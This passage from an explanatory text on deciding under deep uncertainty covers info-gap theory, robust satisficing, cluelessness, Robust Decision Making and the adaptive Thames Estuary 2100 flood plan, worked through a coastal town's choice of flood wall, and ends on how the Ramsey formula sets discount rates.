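Ben-Haim's info-gap theory starts from a best estimate and a result that the decision-maker needs. The town first sets the highest cost it can accept. It then works out how far its estimate could be from the truth before each option exceeded that limit:

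robustness(option) = the largest error α such that the option stays within the limit for every value within α of the estimate

The town chooses the most robust option. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, compares this with ordinary optimising, in which the decision-maker picks the option that gives the best result if the estimate is correct.

Suppose the best estimate of p is 5 per cent and the limit on expected cost is £70 million. The low wall stays within the limit until p reaches 9.3 per cent, so it can tolerate an error of 4.3 percentage points. The expandable wall can tolerate 6.9 points. The barrier exceeds the limit even at the best estimate. If the town could afford only £60 million, only the low wall would be within the limit, and if it could afford £112 million, the barrier would be the most robust. Ben-Haim considers this dependence on the limit appropriate, because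 the right choice under uncertainty depends on what the decision-maker needs.

The main critic of info-gap theory, the operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich, argues in *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012) that it measures robustness only around the estimate, when under severe uncertainty the estimate is poor and the truth may be far from it. The flood example shows how this could mislead. With a limit of £65 million, the low wall tolerates an error of 2.4 points and the expandable wall 2.1, so the low wall ranks higher under info-gap. If the true probability is 40 per cent, choosing the low wall adds more than £50 million to the expected cost.

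Ben-Haim replies that the analysis keeps widening the range of possible errors until the option fails, rather than stopping at a fixed distance from the estimate. The analyst then judges whether the option tolerates a large enough error to give confidence. A tolerance of 2.4 points is small, so on his account the town should not feel safe with either wall at that limit. This answers the charge that info-gap creates false confidence, but to call a tolerance large or small, the analyst needs some idea of how wrong the estimate could plausibly be, and the theory is meant for cases where nobody has one. Keith Hayes and colleagues made a similar criticism in a 2013 review, which Sniedovich's website quotes under the title *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*. They object that users introduce judgments of plausibility ad hoc, which contradicts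 the theory's own premise.

The two sides also dispute whether info-gap is new. Sniedovich's 2010 article *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* presents it as a simple case of Wald's worst-case rule. Ben-Haim accepts that an observer can always describe an info-gap choice as a worst-case choice by assuming a suitable range of error, but he denies that the two rules lead to the same choice when the planner already has a range in mind. Suppose the town believes that p could be as high as 60 per cent and has a budget of £100 million. A worst-case planner would build the barrier because it has the better worst case, at £112 million. An info-gap planner would build the expandable wall because it stays within budget until p reaches about 40 per cent, whereas the barrier exceeds the budget even at the best estimate.

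Ben-Haim also argues that, under certain conditions, the most robust option is the one most likely to succeed, even if nobody knows the probabilities. The simplest case is a choice between a familiar technology with a known result and a promising new one. If the familiar technology meets the requirement, keeping it is certain to succeed. If it doesn't, switching cannot lower the chance of success. Both conclusions hold whatever the new technology's odds are. But real choices seldom include an option with a certain result, and a planner would have to check that the conditions of the more general theorems are met before relying on them.

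### Good enough, in how many futures?

Info-gap is one form of robust satisficing, which means choosing an option that is good enough in as many futures as possible. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes robust satisficing as the standard of rational choice when people cannot meaningfully specify probabilities. RAND's researchers recommend a similar standard as part of Robust Decision Making, their procedure for testing plans against many simulated futures.

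The answer depends on the limit the town sets. At £90 million, the low wall is good enough in two futures, the expandable wall in one and the barrier in none. At £120 million, the barrier is good enough in all three and each wall in only two. At £150 million, the barrier and the expandable wall tie, and the town needs another reason to choose between them. RAND's researchers usually set the limit on regret instead, and at £30 million of regret only the expandable wall is good enough in every future.

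Any of the three options can come out best depending on the threshold, so whoever sets it has a large say in the decision. This can be an advantage if an elected council sets it in public, since residents will find it easier to argue about a flood budget than about a probability distribution. But if analysts set it after they have seen the results, they can choose which option comes out best.

One of Mogensen and Thorstad's two challenges to robust satisficing is that it may rely on hidden probabilities. To find that an option works in "more" futures, an analyst has to count them, and counting each future once has the same effect as giving them all equal odds. In 1972, the operational researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged this about their own measure of robustness. Counting probability distributions instead of futures leads to a similar problem, which Savage pointed out. If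 an analyst thinks that 2 per cent and 10 per cent are equally likely to be the correct value of p, she should take the average, 6 per cent, which leaves her with a single probability.

One possible reply draws on the philosopher James Joyce, who holds that people with incomplete evidence should have equally incomplete opinions. On this view, 2 per cent and 10 per cent are parts of one vague opinion, and neither is a candidate for the correct figure, so giving weight to each is not the same as assigning odds. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this is. Practitioners often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct figure exists. The reply also doesn't work for futures, because exactly one of them will happen, and practical studies count futures more often than distributions. For those studies, the safest course is to admit that the count contains a judgement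 about likelihood and to test other ways of counting.

The other challenge is to explain why anyone should settle for good enough. Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea of satisficing in the 1950s, described people who examine options one at a time and stop at the first acceptable one. That saves effort in a long search, but the town already knows all its options. It could instead use Martin Starr's 1966 rule and choose the option that is best under the largest share of probability distributions. If p can be anything from 0 to 75 per cent, the expandable wall is best over 57 per cent of that range, the barrier over 33 per cent and the low wall over 10 per cent.

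Mogensen and Thorstad answer by comparing the rules to elections in which each probability distribution is a voter. Starr's rule resembles plurality voting, where each voter names one favourite, and robust satisficing resembles approval voting, where each voter marks every acceptable candidate. Under plurality voting, similar candidates can split the vote. Suppose the engineers draw up two nearly identical expandable walls, and each is slightly cheaper than the other over half of the range where an expandable wall is best. Each wall gets about 28 per cent of the vote, and the barrier wins with 33 per cent. Under approval voting with a limit of £105 million, both walls are acceptable over about 60 per cent of the range and the barrier over only 33 per cent, so adding the second wall does not help the barrier.

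This defence works only if the threshold is a fixed amount. Adding a new option shifts a regret threshold, as the refunded flood scheme shows, so Mogensen and Thorstad reject RAND's usual way of setting it. They add that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable, it would be a catastrophe even if people could no longer have prevented it, although nobody's regret would be large. They also concede that a voting method without a threshold might be better than approval voting. The comparison gives a reason to prefer robust satisficing to Starr's rule, but not to every alternative.

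Thorstad's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* instead defends robust methods as procedures that help institutions decide, without claiming that they define a right decision. His example is the Thames Estuary 2100 Project, which had to decide how high London's flood wall should be when climate models gave no reliable local forecast for 2100. He argues that robust methods suit such bodies because many people can take part in them and officials can explain the results. Treating the methods as procedures makes them easier to defend as theory but harder to defend on evidence. As he and Mogensen had already pointed out, a procedure needs a record of good results, and nobody has yet been able to observe how these decisions turn out in the long run.

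### Effects that nobody can foresee

All these rules start from a list of costs, and the list leaves out most of what a flood wall will cause. The wall will affect where people live, whom they meet and which children are born, and those children will have descendants. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that such effects are a serious problem for any theory that judges actions by their total consequences. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Foreseeable consequences are a tiny part of the total, so they seem a poor guide to it.

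The usual reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation, though not in fact, since one choice may lead to a far better history than another. If the town has no more reason to expect a tyrant from the barrier than from the low wall, that possibility adds the same amount to the expected harm of both and doesn't affect the comparison. Lenman distrusted this step because it relies on equal odds, which can give different answers when people divide up the possibilities differently.

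Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), defended the step for a narrower class of cases. For example, the barrier might lead to a tyrant when the low wall would not, but the exact reverse is also possible, and no evidence favours either. She called this simple cluelessness and thought that people in such cases can safely decide by the effects they foresee.

In her harder cases, which she called complex cluelessness, people have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions. A flood wall may encourage building behind it, which would make a later breach more destructive. It also protects local businesses, whose taxes could pay for better defences. These effects are not symmetrical, so the town has no reason to assume that they cancel out. Suppose the barrier's long-run effects are worth either £10 billion more or £10 billion less than the low wall's. If the two outcomes are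 equally likely, the expected difference is zero. If one has a 51% chance and the other 49%, the expected difference is £200 million, which is more than the gap between any two options in any column of the table.

A follower of Broome would make a best guess at the probabilities, but the town's decision would then depend on the difference between 49 and 51 per cent, which nobody could defend. Using a range of probabilities avoids that false precision but may not give an answer. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Mogensen argued that a donor who cares impartially about the whole future may be unable to say that an effective malaria charity does more good than one that grants wishes to sick children.

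In 2025 Jesse Clifton and others proposed bracketing, in which people set aside the effects they are clueless about and decide by the rest. The town would then go back to its table of costs. But the answer can change with how people group the effects, for example by date or by the person affected. Lenman himself concluded that people have moral reasons that do not depend on the total of all consequences. For instance, a council may owe its residents protection from floods whatever happens in two thousand years.

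Bracketing and Lenman's view are both close to what public bodies already do, and a town can act under either. But neither justifies ignoring the long run altogether. The study of American referendums found that narrow votes still affected the law decades later, so some distant effects are foreseeable, though predicting that a law will last does not show whether it will do good. None of the formal rules helps with possibilities that nobody has listed, since decision theory, as Manski acknowledges, assumes that the list of possibilities is complete.

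### How much proof to demand

Someone also has to decide which futures are credible enough to go on the list. Philosophers call the danger of getting this wrong inductive risk, which Heather Douglas defined in 2000 as the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a scientific hypothesis. Richard Rudner had argued in 1953 that scientists cannot keep values out of such decisions. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists must judge whether it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more proof that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

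Douglas's example was research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. As with leaks from a nuclear waste repository, demanding more proof of harm means fewer needless precautions but more unprevented harm. We can use the flood example to calculate roughly what a standard of proof implies, considering only the slow and fast futures and the choice between the two walls. If the town builds the expandable wall and the sea rises slowly, it has spent £15 million more than necessary. If it builds the low wall and the sea rises fast, it loses £150 million more than it would have with the expandable one. The second mistake is ten times as costly, so the expandable wall is worth building once the probability of fast rise passes about 9 per cent. An official who refused to prepare until she was 95 per cent sure of fast rise would be acting as though needless preparation were 19 times as bad as the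 avoidable loss.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to others. This works well for uncertainties that statistics can describe. A forecaster, for example, can announce a 30 per cent chance of rain without knowing how people will use the forecast. Under deep uncertainty, however, scientists may have no credible probability to report.

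Manski offers another way to avoid choosing a single hypothesis, which economists call partial identification. Researchers report the whole range of answers that the data and well-supported assumptions allow. Suppose a town asks 100 riverside households whether they have ever been flooded, and 80 reply, half of them saying yes. At least 40 of the 100 have been flooded and at most 60, depending on the 20 that did not reply. In general:

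share of "yes" among replies × response rate ≤ true share ≤ share of "yes" among replies × response rate + share missing

A larger survey with the same response rate would leave the same gap of 20 percentage points. The researchers could close the gap by assuming that households that did not reply resemble those that did, which gives exactly 50 per cent, but households that have never flooded may be less likely to reply. Stronger assumptions narrow the gap but make the conclusion less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

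Weaker assumptions can still narrow a range. In one of Manski's examples, data from three doctors give ranges for their patients' survival rate of 40 to 70 per cent, 20 to 60 per cent and 50 to 100 per cent. If we can credibly assume that the true rate is the same for all three doctors' patients, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50 and 60 per cent.

A decision-maker can apply a rule to the whole range. Suppose one treatment saves between 50 and 60 per cent of patients and another saves between 30 and 90 per cent. Wald's rule selects the first treatment because its worst case is better. Savage's rule selects the second because its largest regret, the shortfall from the better treatment, is 30 percentage points, compared with 40 for the first. A hospital that can divide its patients could reduce the largest regret to about 17 points by giving the second treatment to about 57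 per cent of them.

Manski prefers a criterion based on regret to the usual practice in medical trials, where researchers accept a 5 per cent chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better than the old one, and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of missing one that is. He argues that the theory behind the tests does not justify either figure or account for how much harm each error does. The expected regret from an error includes that harm, because it is the error's probability multiplied by the loss it causes.

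In Manski's scheme, society decides what it values and researchers decide which states of the world are credible. Deciding what is credible also involves values, because Manski accepts that credibility is subjective and hard to define. Suppose an expert panel reports that the probability of fast sea-level rise is between 2 and 7 per cent. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the town builds the low wall. If the panel also includes a less certain study and reports 2 to 15 per cent, the town builds the expandable wall. The panel could publish both ranges, with the standard of proof used for each, and let the council choose between them.

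## How can a plan be tested against many futures and kept adjustable?

A council can compare three flood defences in three futures in one table, but most real plans are too complicated for that. A model of a river basin or a national energy system may have thirty uncertain inputs, and even if each could take only two values, there would be more than a billion combinations. Robust Decision Making, a procedure developed by RAND researchers, uses computers to test proposed plans against a large sample of these combinations. Analysts look for the conditions in which each plan fails, and the people responsible then revise it, often by deciding less now and setting out in advance what would make them act later.

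### Robust Decision Making, step by step

Analysts usually begin with a forecast and rank the options against it, so anyone who rejects the forecast can reject the ranking too. In Robust Decision Making, they begin with options that somebody already supports and work out which assumptions each one depends on. People who expect different futures may then agree on a plan.

The parties start by framing the problem, which means drawing up four lists:

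- uncertainties that they cannot control, such as how fast the sea rises;
- levers, the actions open to them, such as the height of a wall or a limit on building near the shore;
- relationships, usually in the form of a computer model that calculates results from the uncertainties and the levers;
- measures of success, such as total cost or the number of homes flooded.

Next, the analysts run every option through many futures, each a complete set of values for the uncertain inputs. Each run shows only what would follow if its assumptions held, so nobody has to believe it will come true. The analysts then search the stored results for what each option's failures have in common, compare the options' strengths and weaknesses, and return to the parties with ideas for a better plan. The parties may also change the lists at this point, since seeing a plan fail can remind people of a goal they forgot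 to write down.

### What do the failures have in common?

Suppose the coastal town tests its low wall against 1,000 futures, and the total cost exceeds the council's limit in 200 of them (these figures are invented). A list of 200 failures is not much use to a councillor, so analysts can use scenario discovery to search for a short description that fits most of the failures and few of the successes. They often use the Patient Rule Induction Method, an algorithm that the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999.

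The algorithm treats each future as a point in a space with one dimension for each uncertain input, and it starts with a box around all the points. It tries cutting a thin slice, perhaps 5 per cent of the points, off each side of the box in turn. It keeps the cut that leaves the highest share of failures in the box, and then repeats the process on the smaller box. The slices are thin so that one poor cut does little damage. Two figures describe each box:

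density = failures inside the box ÷ all futures inside the box

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

| Box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 100% |
| Sea rises more than 60 cm | 320 | 180 | 56% | 90% |
| Sea rises more than 60 cm, and people build more than 2,000 homes behind the wall | 180 | 150 | 83% | 75% |
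| Sea rises more than 80 cm, and people build more than 2,000 homes behind the wall | 90 | 86 | 96% | 43% |

Density rises and coverage falls as the box shrinks, so the analyst has to choose where to stop. The box with 180 futures is probably the most useful to the town. It misses 50 failures but suggests a remedy nobody had listed, which is to build the low wall and restrict new housing behind it.

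Analysts usually pick futures to cover the range of possibilities, not to reflect how likely each one is, so a density of 83 per cent does not mean an 83 per cent chance of failure. Boxes also fit some failures badly. If the wall fails whenever sea-level rise and sinking land add up to more than a metre, the boundary between success and failure is diagonal, and the algorithm needs several boxes or a change of axes to describe it.

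The parties can bring in probabilities at the end, when they compare options. In the earlier flood example, the expandable wall became cheaper than the low wall once the probability of fast sea-level rise passed about 7.6 per cent. A council that knows this figure only has to judge whether fast rise is more or less likely than that, so it doesn't need an exact forecast.

### Two climate studies

Robalino and Lempert's 2000 study is an early example of the whole procedure. They asked whether governments should add subsidies for low-carbon technology to a carbon tax, and compared four policies: no action, a tax, a subsidy, and both together. In their model, producers chose among energy technologies and learned from one another's experience, and a new technology could become cheaper as more producers adopted it. A good technology could therefore fail to spread because each producer was waiting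 for others to adopt it first, which economists call a coordination failure.

The model had thirty uncertain inputs. Robalino and Lempert accepted only combinations that reproduced economic growth and the market shares of different energy technologies over the previous fifty years, and used a search algorithm to make the set as varied as possible. Emissions in the middle of the twenty-first century differed by up to a factor of ten across the resulting 1,611 futures, so a good fit to the past did not guarantee a good forecast.

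Both policy instruments adjusted to events. The tax rose every year but dropped back to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy ended once the technology won a set share of the market, or if it had not reached a minimum share after a set number of years. Robalino and Lempert judged each policy by its regret, the gap between its result and that of the best policy for the same future. The tax alone and the combination consistently beat the other two policies. The tax alone did best where coordination failures and climate damage were both small, and the combination did best elsewhere. In the futures where the combination came second, its regret was small.

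They then used an algorithm to search for futures that would overturn this conclusion. It ran for most of the time they were writing the paper and found none. This is a harder test than listing favourable cases, though the algorithm could find only futures that the model could produce.

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to the pace of emissions cuts. The researchers assembled 100 climate-economy models from published parts, with different assumptions about economic growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. They calculated the best path of cuts for each model, tested every path in every model (10,000 combinations), and chose the path with the smallest maximum regret.

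That path ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, earlier than about 80 per cent of the candidates do. Its peak warming averages 2.2°C across the models and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all 10,000 combinations, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches as high as 5°C. The faster path performs better because cutting too little causes more regret than cutting too much. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the ideal amount caused roughly four times as much regret, on average, as emitting 500 billion tonnes less.

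Rennels and colleagues contrast their result with a path that maximises average welfare across the 100 models, with equal weight on each. That path reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later. They attribute the difference to the shift from maximising expected results to avoiding regret, but simple arithmetic complicates this explanation. They also tried choosing the path with the lowest average regret, and it too reached zero in 2050. With equal weights and regret measured in units of welfare,

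average regret = average of the best achievable welfare − average welfare of the chosen path

The first term on the right is the same for every path, so the candidate with the lowest average regret should also have the highest average welfare. Something else must therefore explain at least part of the gap. It may be the units in which the study measures regret, or the researchers may have optimised the welfare-maximising path separately instead of choosing it from the 100 candidates.

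The result also depends heavily on models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, an assumption economists still dispute. These models produce the largest regrets, and without them the analysis would probably favor a slower path. A real government could also begin with fast cuts and change pace as it learned how much damage warming does, an option the candidate paths don't include.

### Signposts and lead times

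To make a plan adaptive, planners identify the assumptions that would make it fail if wrong, then look for ways to protect it. The town might restrict building behind its wall to make trouble less likely, or pay for stronger foundations to make trouble easier to deal with. It also chooses signposts, which are measured quantities such as the local sea level, and sets in advance the level of each that will trigger a new decision.

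In *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013), Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues drew adjustable plans much like an underground railway map. Each line is a measure, such as raising a wall. The line ends where the measure would no longer meet the plan's goals, and stations mark the points where planners can change to another line. A pathway is one route through the map. Planners can often say that a wall will cope with 50 centimetres of sea-level rise even if they don't know whether that will happen in 2050 or 2090.

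They still need dates, because building takes time:

latest decision date = date when the present defence stops being good enough − time needed to plan and build its replacement

If a wall will be too low in 2070 and a new one takes 20 years to build, the town has to decide by 2050. If it decides later, it will spend some years without adequate protection. If new measurements bring the 2070 date forward to 2060, the deadline moves to 2040, because the new wall still takes 20 years. A signpost therefore has to give more warning than the lead time, so water coming over the wall would be too late to serve as one.

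Other events can remove an option before its date arrives. For example, a developer may build on the only suitable site. Planners often have to pay to keep an option open, and they need to know what would close it.

Setting the trigger is also difficult. The town may build too early if a few stormy years are enough to set it off, or too late if it requires proof. This is the choice discussed earlier about how much evidence to demand, but here planners have to make it in advance.

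### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The Thames Barrier, a row of movable steel gates across the river at Woolwich, closes when a storm tide would come over the walls to its west, which keep out ordinary high tides. The walls to its east are higher because they have to hold back storm tides on their own. The barrier protects central London against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first decade, the whole system protects 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion.

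The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. Its *Taking an adaptive approach* explains that the agency checks conditions every five years and updates the whole plan every ten. The 2021 review used ten indicators: sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of defences, use of the Thames Barrier, people and property at risk, erosion and deposition, wildlife habitat, the social and commercial value of the riverside, and attitudes to flood risk. The plan sets the height that each stretch of wall must reach at each stage. Reviews normally change only the dates, but a large change in the projections could lead the agency to switch to another pathway.

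Some indicators were easier to read than others. At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, the sea rose by an average of about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990 onwards. River flows also appeared to be increasing, but they vary so much naturally that the Environment Agency could not tell a lasting change from chance. It had to cancel its survey of public attitudes because of the pandemic. Given this uncertainty, the agency used the highest sea-level projection in the latest UK set for its review, choosing to risk acting too early rather than too late.

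The signpost that changed the plan most was the number of times the barrier closes. Engineers need time between closures to maintain the gates, so the agency set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. Higher walls upstream let the agency leave the barrier open on more tides. *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, by Brand and Haigh, describes a model that estimates when the average will reach 50 by simulating many possible sequences of tides, storm surges, river flows and forecasting errors. The simulations showed that the upstream walls had to be raised by 2050, not 2065, partly because tides follow cycles lasting several years and closures will bunch together at the peaks.

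The Environment Agency updated the plan in 2023. The table compares the original dates with those in the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and current guidance.

| Step | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Raise walls downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choose the barrier's long-term future | 2050 | 2040 |
| Raise walls upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
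| Have the upgraded or new barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream walls again | 2100 | 2090 |

The two largest changes were to the upstream date, which moved because of the projected closures, and the date for choosing a barrier, which moved because the agency decided that planning and approval would take longer than it had allowed. The 2070 date stayed the same because, as *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) explains, the sea had risen at the rate the original plan expected. The agency also found that downstream upgrades need 10 to 15 years of planning instead of 5, so work towards the 2040 deadline has to start between 2025 and 2030. Planners can therefore learn from a review that their own work takes longer than they expected.

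The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the barrier. The agency could upgrade it, or upgrade it later and create four areas of marshland to store floodwater in the meantime. It could build a new barrier with a single set of gates further downstream, at Long Reach or Gravesend Reach. The other three options add a second set of gates and locks for ships, at Long Reach, Gravesend Reach or Woolwich. In 2012 the agency favoured upgrading the barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. It now finds that the first four options have very similar balances of costs and benefits, and that present projections do not justify the expense of locks. But it expects to need locks by 2120 whichever option it chooses, because the barrier may eventually have to close on every high tide.

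Until it chooses, the Environment Agency needs rights to land for every option, in a region where demand for land is very high. The plan also leaves some places less well protected than others. Flooding will become more frequent on the marshes of the outer estuary because the agency considers that better walls would benefit too few properties. Risk will increase in parts of west London when the agency stops closing the barrier for smaller river floods, though it promises other measures there. A limit on closures is a technical maintenance matter that also affects who gets flooded.

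### News since the update

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the barrier may not last as long as the plan assumes. According to a summary of the report in the Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, senior officials at the agency had told ministers that London might need a replacement between 2050 and 2060 because the gates were closing more often than expected. The officials put the cost at £20 billion or more and said construction could take up to 30 years. The agency, whose published deadline is still 2070, replied that it was assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier.

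These dates leave little or no time. A barrier that takes 30 years to build and has to work by 2070 needs a decision by 2040, as the plan provides. If London needs the barrier by 2060, the deadline for deciding moves up to 2030, and for 2050 it has already passed, in 2020. Thirty years is the upper end of the estimate, but even if construction took 20 years, a barrier for 2050 would need a decision by 2030.

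The newspaper also reported that closures could reach 50 a year by 2035. If 50 is an average, the barrier would reach its limit 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls. A single year with 50 closures would be weaker evidence, because the barrier already closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, as Rosanes notes in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*. Rosanes also says that people inside the agency doubt that the upstream work is feasible, because so many landowners would have to take part. If they are right, the agency has no reliable way to act on a good signpost.

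Money is another obstacle. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of all the work from 2023 to 2100, including a replacement barrier, at £16.2 billion, about 50 per cent more than the 2012 estimate. The new figure for the barrier alone is higher than that total. The agency already expected the main government grant to fall short and has to seek contributions from businesses, landowners and others who benefit.

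### What is waiting worth?

The Thames plan deliberately delays its most expensive choice. Economists have studied the value of such delay since Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should count the lost flexibility against any irreversible step.

Suppose a project costs 100 and will prove to be worth either 160 or 40, with even odds. A government that builds now gains 60 or loses 60, so its expected gain is zero. A government that can find out first will build only if the answer is 160:

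build now: ½ × 60 + ½ × (−60) = 0

learn first: ½ × 60 + ½ × 0 = 30

Learning first is worth 30, minus the cost of the delay. The whole gain comes from avoiding the bad outcome, so if the chance of that outcome were 10 per cent instead of 50, learning first would avoid an expected loss of only 6.

This calculation uses known odds, but a government with only a rough range can still use it. If research and holding the site cost 12, waiting is better than both building now and giving up as long as the chance of the bad outcome is between 20 and 80 per cent. Two advisers who put that chance at 30 and 70 per cent could agree to wait, even though they would disagree about whether to build if they had to decide today.

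Waiting is worth less if the new evidence is unreliable. If research gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, learning first is worth 18 instead of 30, and only 6 after paying the 12. If nobody expects to know more in ten years than now, the government has no information to gain by waiting and would only postpone the argument.

Delay can also do harm. If each year without a flood defence carries a 1 per cent chance of a flood that causes losses of 1,000, three years of waiting cost about 30 on average, which cancels the gain. Putting off emissions cuts adds carbon dioxide to the air that later governments cannot easily remove. In such cases acting and waiting both close off some future options, so it is misleading to call either one "keeping options open". Waiting is also the wrong choice if the lead time is longer than the warning time, as it may now be for the Thames Barrier.

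Governments can sometimes pay now for the ability to respond later. The town's expandable wall offers this, but costs £15 million more than the low wall if the sea rises slowly. The Environment Agency will be paying for something similar if it secures land for every barrier option, as it intends to. The four options are so close on present figures that choosing one early would gain the agency little, but waiting will help only if better information shows a clearer difference between them.

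### Do these methods improve decisions?

Since nobody has a long-run record of how decisions made with these methods turn out, researchers have tested parts of the approach in experiments.

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Min Gong, Robert Lempert and colleagues asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, given several goals and a very uncertain future. Participants explored the options with similar computer tools, but some saw a set of scenarios for the future and others saw a probabilistic forecast. The two groups explored the options in much the same way, but those who saw scenarios more often chose strategies that performed well across the whole range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

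The experiment shows that presentation can change a choice, but not that the change is an improvement. If the forecast was accurate, people who concentrated on the worst cases may have given up a lot of fish for protection they did not need. Lempert also helped to develop Robust Decision Making, so a test by researchers with no stake in the method would be more convincing.

There is less evidence of how the methods work in practice. Stanton and Roelich's *Decision making under deep uncertainties* (2021) reviewed how applicable they are in practice, a question the technical literature had largely neglected. Case studies are plentiful, but public bodies that have recorded what they would have done without the methods are much harder to find. Use is limited partly by cost, and RAND's researchers acknowledge that many organisations cannot afford to build the models a full analysis needs.

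The US Bureau of Reclamation and the parties that share the Colorado River used Robust Decision Making to identify where their water supply was vulnerable. Four neighbouring cities in North Carolina used a version of it to coordinate their water plans. The Environment Agency's 2020 flood strategy for England recommends adaptive pathways to flood authorities. These cases show that officials can work with the methods and that rival parties can sometimes use them to reach agreement.

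The Thames plan has the longest record, but so far it shows only that an agency can monitor a plan and revise it in time. The agency measured what it had promised to measure, found that some of its dates were wrong, and changed them well before any wall failed. It is not yet clear whether a government will choose and pay for a barrier when the deadline arrives, which is a harder test. Robalino and Lempert did not examine how one legislature could make later ones follow an adaptive plan. A sudden £20 billion is also hard to fit into a budget process that starts from last year's spending.

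### Who chooses the futures?

Critics of these methods object that analysts can steer the result without stating a probability. Analysts decide which inputs may vary and how far, and a plan looks robust if they leave out the futures in which it fails. Robalino and Lempert, for example, assumed that no technology would spread faster than the fastest in the past. This assumption sensibly excludes fantasies, but it also excludes a break with experience, which a test under deep uncertainty ought to allow. Thresholds matter just as much. The coastal town's choice of wall changed when the council changed the cost it would accept.

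Defenders reply that the parties to the decision set these terms themselves when they frame the problem, by naming the uncertainties and measures. If somebody distrusts the range of futures, the analysts can add more and run the model again. A farmer who fears a longer drought than the engineers expect can have it included without first proving that it is likely. This is an advantage over a single forecast, which dissenters can only attack.

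How far the reply succeeds depends on the process. Participants can ask for a new future only if the model can represent it, and few of them can check the model. Well-funded groups can send their own experts to every meeting. On the Thames, the agency showed draft recommendations to its partners and then to the public, but its engineers had already set the limit of 50 closures. An analyst can reduce the problem by publishing the futures and the model and showing how the answer changes with the threshold, so that opponents can try to find where the result fails.

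The people who will live with a barrier in 2120 cannot take part in planning it. Others have to decide how much weight to give their interests, and may do so when they choose a measure of success, before the first model run. Robalino and Lempert measured regret in the present value of world economic output, so a discount rate had already reduced the weight of later gains and losses in all 1,611 of their futures.

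## How much should effects on later generations count?

Analysts usually reduce a future cost or benefit by a fixed percentage for every year until it arrives:

present value = future value ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

The reduction compounds, so small differences in the rate have very large effects over a century. A benefit of £1 billion in 100 years counts today for about £138 million at 2 per cent, £32 million at 3.5 per cent and £1.2 million at 7 per cent. A government that used 7 per cent would refuse to spend £2 million now to gain that £1 billion. Even a low rate leaves almost nothing over the life of a nuclear waste repository. At 1 per cent, a death valued at $10 million counts for less than $500 if it happens in a thousand years.

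The usual justification for discounting is that later people will probably be richer and that society may prefer to have good things sooner. Inflation isn't a reason to discount, because analysts remove it first.

### Deriving the rate

The standard formula takes its name from Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who published a theory of national saving in 1928. It starts from an objective function that adds up people's wellbeing over time:

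total welfare = sum over all years t of u(c_t) ÷ (1 + δ)^t

Here c_t is the average person's consumption in year t, and u is the wellbeing it brings. The rate of pure time preference, δ, reduces the weight on wellbeing simply because it comes later.

An extra pound adds less wellbeing the richer its owner already is. Economists usually assume that its value is proportional to c^(−μ), where μ measures how quickly extra income loses value. If μ is 1, a pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if μ is 2, a quarter as much. If consumption grows at a rate g, it is (1 + g)^t times today's level in year t, so compared with a pound today,

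value of a pound in year t = 1 ÷ [(1 + δ)^t × (1 + g)^(μt)]

Each year therefore divides the value by (1 + δ)(1 + g)^μ. For small percentages, that is close to 1 + δ + μg, which gives the Ramsey formula:

discount rate = δ + μ × g

Growth is the only one of the three terms that is a question of fact, though nobody knows what it will be a century from now. If consumption shrinks, g is negative and the second term gives later people more weight, because they will be poorer.

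The value of μ is partly a factual question. Economists can estimate it from how people save, insure themselves and vote on taxes. But those choices show how people treat their own money or their neighbours', and using the same number to compare a Londoner today with one in 2126 is an ethical decision. After a century of 2 per cent growth, people would be about seven times as rich as now, so an extra pound for them would count as much as 14p for people today if μ is 1, but only 2p if μ is 2.

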